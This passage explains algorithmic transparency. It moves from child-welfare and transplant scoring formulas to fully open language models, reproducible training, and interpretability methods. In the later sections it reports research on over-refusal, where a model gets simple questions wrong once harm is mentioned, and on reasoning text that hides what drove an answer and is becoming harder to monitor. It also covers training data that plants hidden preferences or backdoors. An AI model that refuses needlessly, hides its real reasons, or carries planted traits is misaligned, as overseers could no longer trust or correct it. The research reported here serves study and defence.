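The county published far more than most, including reports on the method and variables, and commissioned outside reviews. In an ethics review, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill judged the tool appropriate if the county took certain precautions, and argued that declining to use the most accurate predictor would itself raise ethical problems. A 2019 Stanford evaluation found that screeners using the tool identified more children who needed help, and found no sign that the tool had widened racial gaps in investigations.

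Later studies were less favourable. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and interviewed screeners. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The screeners reduced the gap to 9 points, partly by considering details of the call that the tool did not use. The county replied that the comparison was hypothetical, because it had never meant the tool to decide alone.

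The developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, made a before-and-after comparison with the economist Katherine Rittenhouse. They reported that racial disparities narrowed once the county adopted the tool. The developers had an interest in this result, but it does not contradict Cheng's. Screeners could make fairer decisions with the tool than without it, even if the tool's own recommendations were more unequal than the screeners' decisions.

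In a 2023 study, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, mostly at the American Civil Liberties Union, questioned choices that no accuracy test would settle. For example, the tool gave a household the score of its highest-scoring child. It also counted events a parent can never undo, such as a past stay in jail. The writer Virginia Eubanks had objected in 2018 that county records contain more about poor families, because wealthier ones pay privately for treatment and childcare. The tool also predicts whether the county will remove a child, which is not the same as whether the child will be harmed.

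The county revised the tool several times and was still using it in 2023. That year, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Families could not see their scores, so parents had no way to dispute them.

### What delayed correction

| Fault | Formula in use from | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Liver score, cancer | 2018 | October 2022 |
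| Liver score, age | 2018 | Changes planned, TBS still listed in July 2026 |
| Kidney equations, race | 1999 | 2021 |
| Allegheny tool, racial disparity | 2016 | Several revisions, still disputed in 2023 |

The kidney equations took longest to fix, partly because nobody was responsible for them. Researchers published them and laboratories adopted them one by one. Once two organisations gave the job to a task force, it took about a year. The liver scheme had a monitoring committee, which helps explain why the cancer fault lasted less than five years. But deaths on the waiting list, one of the scheme's main measures of success, can fall even as younger patients wait longer.

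Missing data made the faults harder to prove. Nobody can observe how long a transplant patient would have lived without the new liver, and few kidney patients have their GFR measured directly. If Allegheny's screeners decide not to investigate a report, the county may never learn whether the child was harmed. In all three cases the developers predicted something they could count, which differed from what patients or families cared about.

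Recomputing every patient's score would not have revealed the age fault, because the calculation worked as designed and the fault came from the decision to stop at five years. Narayanan and colleagues complain that public discussion of the TBS focused on its inputs, when the quantity a formula predicts often matters more for fairness.

Data scientists often miss faults planted in a readable model, but the patient group saw the problem with the five-year limit before the scheme began. The longest delay came after the group's warning, because nobody had to act on it or explain publicly why they hadn't. The American transplant network, by contrast, could order every hospital to correct its waiting list.

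### The case for openness

Publishing the formulas was still useful, despite these delays. Attia and colleagues could add cancer to simulated patients only because they could calculate the score themselves, and Meredith needed Harrison's calculator to see how it treated people her age. Anyone with a spreadsheet could work out how the race multiplier affected a patient. In Allegheny, outside researchers needed the county's data as well as its published methods. By contrast, the COMPAS formula was secret, so Rudin and ProPublica could still disagree about whether it depended on race.

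Although the TBS formula had been published, the patient organisations said in 2025 that the weight of each variable was unclear to them, and they asked for independent experts to review the calculation.

The published cases may also make the correction of open formulas look slower than it is. A fault in a secret formula can last for decades without anyone outside learning of it, so it never enters the comparison. The three cases therefore cannot show whether secret formulas are corrected faster or more slowly than published ones. They do suggest that public bodies could easily improve the process by naming, for each formula they publish, someone who must answer criticisms by a fixed date. The patient group of 2015 would then at least have had a reply to dispute before the first liver was offered.

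## Does publishing everything about a language model make it understandable?

The liver, kidney and child-welfare formulas are all regressions, so a critic with the formula can recompute a score and see which numbers produced it. A developer can publish a language model just as completely, but the critic would then have to examine billions of weights and more training text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

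Many supporters of openness expect a full release to solve much of the black-box problem. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit institute that makes the OLMo models, argues that researchers without the weights, training data and methods are "left studying a black box". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, lists the freedom to "understand how its results are generated" among the freedoms of open-source AI. Outsiders need the training data to answer some questions about a model, but having it may not be enough to explain why the model gives a particular answer.

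### What fully open models include

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Outsiders normally get only the final weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with all or nearly all of its training data and code, and often the checkpoints.

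Ai2 announced the OLMo project in May 2023, and according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026) it wanted researchers to be able to study every aspect of how a model is made. The third generation, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, comes with the data and checkpoints for every stage of training. Ai2 also published the logs and the code for cleaning the data, training the models and testing them. Other fully open models are useful for different kinds of research:

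| Model | Developer | Parameters in the largest version | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Ai2 | 32 billion | Following a model through every stage of training |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | 12 billion | Comparing models of different sizes that had the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each |
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion (first release) | Studying a model trained on more than 1,000 languages |
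| Marin | An open project that began at Stanford | 32 billion | Seeing which experiments the developers tried and why |

Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link experiments to a public discussion, a log and a short conclusion, so outsiders can follow decisions that most developers never write down.

It is not always clear whether a model counts as "fully open". DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes reports, came with its weights, code and the data for its last stage of training. *Project Greenhouse* does not count it as fully open, because its developers started from another organisation's model whose original training data is not fully available. The chip company AMD built a fully open model with OLMo's code and mostly public data, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Instella*. But AMD used Qwen, an open-weight model whose own training data is undisclosed, to generate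 new maths problems from those in a public dataset. The new problems made up only about 0.05% of the tokens in the second stage of training.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how developers trained the base model. Fully open models met about 16 criteria on average, and open-weight models met about five. Part of that gap follows from the definition of fully open, because publishing data and code counts towards both that label and the score. No release met the criterion for reporting train-test overlap, which is how much of the test material also appears in the training data. Outsiders can at least search for this overlap themselves when a model is fully open.

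Newer releases are not reliably better documented. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that scores fell in 11 and rose in six. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 lost credit on three criteria, including how much computing the final training run took, and gained it on three others. Readers who fill such gaps from an older report have to assume that nothing changed.

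### Disclosure by the leading companies

Most people use models from companies that publish much less. The 17-point fall in transparency scores that Smith and colleagues cite comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
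|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

Neither the rise nor the fall is a like-for-like comparison. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which prompted many to publish information for the first time. In 2025 they changed the criteria and made several harder to meet, according to the index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

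But some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and stricter criteria alone probably don't explain drops that large.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. Whether a company released its model's weights was a poor predictor of how much else it disclosed. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index doesn't score Ai2, EleutherAI or the Swiss developers of Apertus, so it can't be used to tell whether fully open models are becoming more or less common.

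Download figures give some idea of how much people use models with disclosed training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that these models' share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Small models for sorting and searching text dominated downloads in 2022, and large models that generate text or images became far more popular later. The figures therefore reflect a change in technology as well as a decline in disclosure.

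### Why open-source software is a poor guide

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning behind open-source software mostly fails for language models, even fully open ones. Much of the case for open models comes from that reasoning, which is that anyone can read a program's source code, and bugs are easy to find if enough people look for them. The researchers work at ETH Zurich, which helped to build Apertus.

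A programmer who distrusts a released program can rebuild it from the source code and compare the result with the release bit by bit. The equivalent for a language model is to train it again. Retraining is too expensive for almost everyone, and it produces different weights even with the same data and code.

Faults are also harder to repair in a language model. A programmer can usually fix a security flaw by changing a few lines, and the pneumonia researchers could correct the asthma fault by changing one weight. But nobody knows which of a language model's billions of weights to change. Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples, but Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the fault. They conclude that a developer can be sure of removing a fault only by retraining from scratch. Even then, the retrained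 model may produce a different bad output that nobody has seen before.

Developers also cannot recall a faulty model after publishing it. People who run their own copies may never hear about a corrected version, and those who have fine-tuned theirs may be unable to switch to it. Users of ordinary software have a good reason to install an update because the flaw usually endangers them, but a language model's faults can harm other people instead. For example, an employer who screens job applications with an old copy has little reason to replace it if the fault only hurts applicants.

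For the black-box problem, the most important difference between source code and a language model is that people write source code to be read. A reviewer can usually tell what a line of code does. Zingg and colleagues argue that nobody can currently read a model's weights this way, and that the training data is too large to inspect closely, even with automated tools.

Their comparison is a little generous to software, since it is based on what users could check rather than what they usually do check. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that secures much of the internet, for about two years before anyone reported it. But OpenSSL's developers could fix the flaw quickly once they knew of it, which supports the point about repairs.

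The software analogy also works for the parts of a model release that are ordinary code. Reviewers can find bugs in the scripts that clean the data or run the training, and Zingg and colleagues accept this as a real benefit. They also accept that outsiders can search the data and retrain parts of a model as a rough check, but they argue that a full release can help attackers as well as defenders. They expect some of these conclusions to change as tools for analysing models improve.

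### Why retraining gives different weights

Retraining gives different weights because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001

The order of addition changes the answer. On the top line, the computer adds 0.4 to 1000 and rounds the result to 1000, then does the same with the other 0.4. On the bottom line, it adds the two small numbers first to get 0.8, then adds that to 1000 and rounds 1000.8 to 1001.

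Real computers keep more digits, but training a language model involves a vast number of long sums. Developers train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum among thousands of parallel units and combine the partial results. The order of addition depends on the hardware, so two types of GPU can get slightly different totals from the same numbers. The training program uses those totals to adjust the weights, so each later step starts from slightly different weights.

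The two finished models may perform about equally well. But if a retrained model differs from the released one, an auditor has no simple way to tell whether the cause is rounding or data that the developer used and did not publish.

Researchers have looked for ways to check a training run without repeating it. Zingg and colleagues consider the existing methods either too easy to fool or too expensive for large models. Another approach is to train the model on secure hardware that certifies what it ran. This has worked only for small models and fine-tuning, and the auditor has to trust whoever certifies the hardware, usually its manufacturer.

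### How OPEN-1B lets anyone replay a step

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) deal with the rounding problem by making every machine do the arithmetic in the same order. They work for Gensyn, which develops tools for checking this kind of computation. OPEN-1B is a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of every sum on every type of hardware. It also removes less obvious differences, such as how chips round when they multiply two numbers and add a third. Some chips round once and others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. It calculates each random number directly from a starting value and a position in the sequence, so the numbers don't depend on how many GPUs share the work. A separate program fixes the order of the training text in a similar way.

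An auditor can then check a step of the training as follows:

1. Download a checkpoint. Gensyn published one for every 100 steps.
2. Reconstruct the exact text that the 48 GPUs processed in the next step.
3. Do each GPU's share of the work in turn on a single machine, and add up the results in the original order.
4. Update the weights and calculate a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the result. If it matches the hash that Gensyn published, the step is correct to the last bit.

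The audit software runs on ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards as well as on specialist hardware. But a typical step covers 4.7 million tokens. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100, the powerful GPU they trained on, would need about 15 minutes to replay one step and more than two years to replay all 80,957. They therefore want many volunteers to share the work. If each volunteer replayed the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints, about 810 people could cover the whole run. Until they do, some of the record will remain unchecked, even though anyone could check it.

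Fixing the order made training about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary program on the same GPUs, and closer to seven times slower when the time Gensyn spent calculating a hash after every step is included. Partly because of the cost, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for a model of similar size, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for Ai2's model. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to accept such a slowdown unless a law or a large customer requires it.

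Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as proprietary. The project aims to replace trust with checking, but auditors who cannot inspect the library would have to trust Gensyn that it does what it should.

### Why a verified record is not an explanation

A complete audit would prove that Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on the published data in the published way, which is valuable because it would rule out secret additions to the data. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, but say it allows an auditor to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This goes too far, because the auditor can be certain which text Gensyn used but not what the model learned from it. In Creel's terms, the audit provides run transparency, but the algorithm the model learned still exists only as 1.6 billion numbers.

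OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens of data are roughly 300 billion words, which would take a person about 2,300 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Automated searches help, but only if the auditor knows what to look for.

Training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything that looks suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so the lists probably contained traces of the first model's weights rather than a code that anyone could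 read.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then began answering unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and gave the telegraph as an example of a major recent invention. A reviewer could have checked every bird name in the training data against an old book and found no errors.

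In both cases the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on a narrow set of examples. The same examples might have little effect if a developer scattered them through hundreds of billions of tokens. In one case, better records would also have helped, because a full account of the number lists would include the instruction to love owls. But a reviewer could not have predicted the effect of the bird names from any record, and the researchers had to train the model and ask it questions to find out.

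### What researchers have learned from open models

Open data is still very useful because it lets researchers investigate where a model's behaviour came from. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's weights contain no links back to the training data. Anyone who wants to connect the two needs access to both.

Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens an OLMo model was trained on for passages that match part of the model's answer word for word. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches, since a common phrase like "on the other hand" would match millions of documents. It then shows the user the documents most relevant to the conversation, all within a few seconds.

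Suppose an OLMo model gets the date of a battle wrong. A user might use OLMoTrace to find a web page in the training data with the same sentence and the same mistake. That page is a plausible source, but the model might have learned the date from 50 other pages that worded it differently, which OLMoTrace would miss because it looks for exact wording. Its developers warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer.

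Other researchers look for patterns across many answers. Yuan He and colleagues counted how often different names appear in OLMo's training data, in a study that Ai2 cites as an example of what OLMo makes possible. They tested the models on facts that can be stated in either direction, such as "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A". The models were better at recognising a fact when it began with a common name and ended with a rare one than when it was stated the other way round. This partly explains a type of mistake that would seem arbitrary without access to the training data.

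Open data has also helped researchers study memorisation, where a model can repeat passages from its training data word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginning of a passage from the models' public training data and checked whether they continued it exactly. They found that larger models memorised more, and that models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times. Developers can therefore reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about ten times less often.

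Pythia's developers used their fixed data order to test whether models better remember passages seen late in training. The order made little difference, so a developer can't protect private information by putting it near the beginning. They also repeated the last part of training from earlier checkpoints, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a standard test. This is stronger evidence than a word count because the researchers changed only the data.

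Open data can also reveal test contamination, where test questions appear in the training data and a model may get a high score by remembering the answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures the effect by training small models on data with different numbers of copies of a maths test. Performance rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number. With a closed model, outsiders can't check the training data for test questions, so they have to take the developer's word that a score is genuine.

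Checkpoints let researchers see when a model acquires an ability. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines about 20 checkpoints from each of several OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 models to find out whether they learn skills in a similar order. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses a language model's internal activity to help predict activity in the brains of people processing the same text. As training continues, the predictions improve more for the left side of the brain. Using ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, the researchers found that this difference emerges together with the model's command of grammar. They chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model of its size with enough public checkpoints.

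These studies explain tendencies, such as why models memorise some passages and not others, but rarely why a model gave a particular answer. To explain that, researchers need methods for examining the network's internal activity, or a model designed to be interpretable, such as Steerling-8B.

### Faults in the training of open models

Marin's public records include faults that the developers traced to a cause and at least one that they did not. Near the end of training their 32-billion-parameter model, they switched to higher-quality data, and two problems appeared. According to Marin's retrospective, one came from a stored copy of a maths dataset, which contained questions from GSM8K, a widely used test of school maths. The other was a sudden shift in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. This happened because the shuffling method had not mixed the data well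 enough. The team cleaned the data, changed the shuffling method and repeated this part of the training. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that the new method removed the shift completely.

Gensyn traced a more technical fault in OPEN-1B. To save time, its developers had the training program round most of the weights to whole-number multiples of a step size for its calculations, and also let it adjust the step size. After about 2,000 training steps, the first part of the network became wildly unstable. The developers changed one component at a time, including the method for reading the data and the order of the sums, but the fault disappeared only when they stopped rounding the weights in this way.

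The step size had grown larger than the weights. If all the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the step size is 3, every weight rounds to zero and the calculation loses the information in them. Donaghy and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the step size from the weights at every step, which added only about 2% to the training time.

Both teams could trace these faults because people had designed the parts that failed. Someone who knows what a shuffle or a step size should do can recognise when it goes wrong. Nobody designed the connections that a network learns, so there is no intended behaviour to check them against.

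Marin's unexplained fault happened earlier in the same training run. The loss had been spiking occasionally and soon returning to its previous level, but after one spike it stayed slightly higher. Marin's public report says it "just didn't settle back. I dunno why." The team had noticed unusually large changes to the weights before each spike, but limiting those changes did not help much. They tried skipping the step where the trouble began, and then using a different training algorithm, without lasting success.

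Finally they added QK-Norm, which limits the size of certain numbers the network uses to compute how relevant each earlier word is to the next one. The spikes stopped, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. But QK-Norm makes many networks more stable, so its success here explains little about why this spike did lasting damage when the earlier ones had not.

The public log did help people criticise the model. About a month before the report, a team member posted a chart of the spikes, and several people replied that they were a bad sign. Others thought the model would be fine, and the team carried on. The critics were right, although they could not explain the spikes either.

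## Can a large model be explained after it is trained?

Marin's team had every weight of their model after the damaging spike but still could not say what had gone wrong inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by studying the trained network. They look for parts whose role a person can describe, then work out how those parts combine to produce an answer. Unlike LIME and SHAP, this work requires the model's weights, so outsiders can do it only on models that a developer has released or given them access to.

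### Why single neurons can mislead

One way to explain a trained model is to label what each neuron responds to, but this is difficult because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked even harder to explain this way. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a 2023 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a person scored the neurons of a small language model. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

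The usual explanation is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, because each feature is a pattern across several neurons. In this invented example, two neurons represent three features:

| Feature present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's row and adds the results. A text about cats scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other features. If the network treats negative scores as zero, it gets the right answer. But a legal text about cats gives the neurons values of 0.5 and 0.87, and both features score 0.5, half their true strength.

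Such errors matter little if the features rarely occur together. If each appears on one page in a hundred, independently of the others, any given two will appear together on only one page in 10,000. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn arrangements like this one when features are rare enough. Someone who studied only neuron 2 would see it rise for legal language and fall for Hebrew, but would not know that the network also represents cats.

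However, a neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that two features can share two neurons without interfering if their patterns are at right angles, even though both neurons respond to both features.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activity at one point, a list of numbers x, and converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

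f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity x̂. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. If λ is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. CORELS penalizes extra rules in much the same way.

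Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this step in a related method for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The layer it studies produces 4,096 numbers for each token. The method converts these into scores for 32,768 possible concepts and keeps the 16 strongest. In one training run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing until the researchers added a term to revive them.

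The training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a description, such as "Hebrew text". Researchers can test the description by checking how well it predicts the feature's strength in new passages. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers used the method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

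### How an attribution graph traces an answer

A list of features shows what a network represents but not how it reaches an answer. In 2025 Anthropic published a method, called attribution graphs, for tracing the steps that lead to an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a substitute for part of each layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. For a particular prompt, they add corrections wherever the substitute's output differs from the real layer's. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which is how much it draws on each earlier word. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in a graph, delete the weak arrows, and group similar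 features together.

One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". With invented numbers, the input to a feature for saying "Austin" might look like this:

| Source | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
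|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Name a capital | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Dallas, directly | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correction | | | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **5.1** |

The table resembles the one for the loan applicant, but it applies to a single prompt. A different question about Dallas would need a new graph.

The graph is also only a hypothesis about the real model, because the researchers built it from a substitute for that model. They tested it by replacing the Texas features inside the original model with California features, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state and uses it to find the capital. If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the change should not have produced "Sacramento".

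The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes as examples. Without the corrections, the substitute picked the same next token as the real model only about half the time. A person needed several hours to work through even a prompt of a few dozen words.

Because the method holds attention fixed, it also cannot explain why the model drew on one word and not another, which is sometimes the main question. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to simple questions when the user mentions a harmful purpose. They wrote 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly when asked plainly, but only 48.1% of them when the user first stated a harmful intention.

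They traced the errors to attention. A network sets how much to draw on an earlier word by matching a "query" from the current position with a "key" from the earlier one. Harm-detecting features on the key side combined with a refusal feature on the query side to lower the correct answer's score. When they suppressed that one refusal feature, out of a large dictionary, accuracy rose to 93%. This reversed most of the effect, with a net gain of about 58 questions out of the 67 the model had got wrong. Goel and colleagues present this as an informal early result, and two-choice questions are much simpler than most of what people ask a model. The fix is still close to how the pneumonia researchers corrected the asthma fault.

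### Whether the features belong to the model

Critics doubt that the features are really the parts a model uses. If they were, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model should find mostly the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that features often turned out vaguer than their labels. For example, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

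Breiman's Rashomon effect also applies to these explanations. Some of the disagreement may be harmless. One run might produce a single feature for dogs and another might produce ten for separate breeds, and both would be accurate. But an auditor who finds no feature for, say, deception can't conclude much from that, because another run might have produced one.

Comparison with random baselines exposes a more serious problem. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that common scores often failed to distinguish these models from trained ones. One possible reason is that text already has structure, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to Hebrew may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

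In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Versions with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing a model's behaviour. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the true features, an autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 9% of the features. Good reconstruction and readable labels, which developers usually report, are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

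Every sparse autoencoder also leaves part of the activity unexplained. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on the company's GPT-4 model. When they substituted its reconstruction for the real activity, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this kind of error "shows no signs of going away". It is unclear what the unexplained part contains, and a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on it.

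Experiments that change a feature, like the one that produced "Sacramento", answer some of these objections because they test the original model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that a feature can help to rebuild a model's activity without causing anything the model does. Changing such a feature would not affect the model's behavior, so these experiments would expose the problem. But they can also mislead. When researchers switch off one component, later ones may compensate, so a component can look unimportant when it normally matters. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that builds language models to be interpretable from the start, so they have an interest in showing that models can't be explained well after training.

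### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than the model's internal computation, but it does not necessarily describe that computation, because the model produces it the same way it produces any other text, by predicting tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did arithmetic didn't match its internal computation. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from textbooks.

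In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues measured how often this happens. They added hints to the answer to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so a reader of the reasoning would usually have seen no sign of what changed the answer.

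Huang and colleagues at the non-profit lab Transluce looked for the missing reasons inside the model. They trained a second language model to answer questions about Llama from its active concepts alone. The second model could detect the use of secret hints that Llama did not report when asked. When Llama refused a harmful request, it typically gave the user's safety as the reason, while the second model gave legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which makes the second answer plausible. But Huang and colleagues call using the second model to explain refusals speculative, since an active concept need not have caused the refusal.

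A model's written reasoning is still useful for supervising it, especially on hard problems where the model does better if it writes down intermediate steps. That advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

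### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued that researchers had misread the cat-and-car neuron, which he had helped to publicise. On a second look, the neuron seemed to detect V shapes. It responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If the neuron does detect V shapes, the network had grouped similar things together, and only the labels people gave them were unrelated.

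Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire related meanings as they grow. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions of its activity. In a preliminary check of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

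Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026), that figure can't be compared directly with the later 90%, because it came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata has since re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer and still shows a large improvement, though the result depends on how broadly a person defines one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

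Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In a newer Qwen model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, which a judge model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with the description. More impressively, the descriptions helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

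Even a label for every neuron might not explain the model. An EBM's curves are the whole model, but a language model passes each layer's output through many more layers, and its behaviour often depends on combinations of neurons. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata replies, in effect, that neurons become easier to explain as more of them are understood, because each explanation limits what neighbouring neurons can be doing. Nobody has yet shown this for a whole language model.

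### A turn to narrower goals

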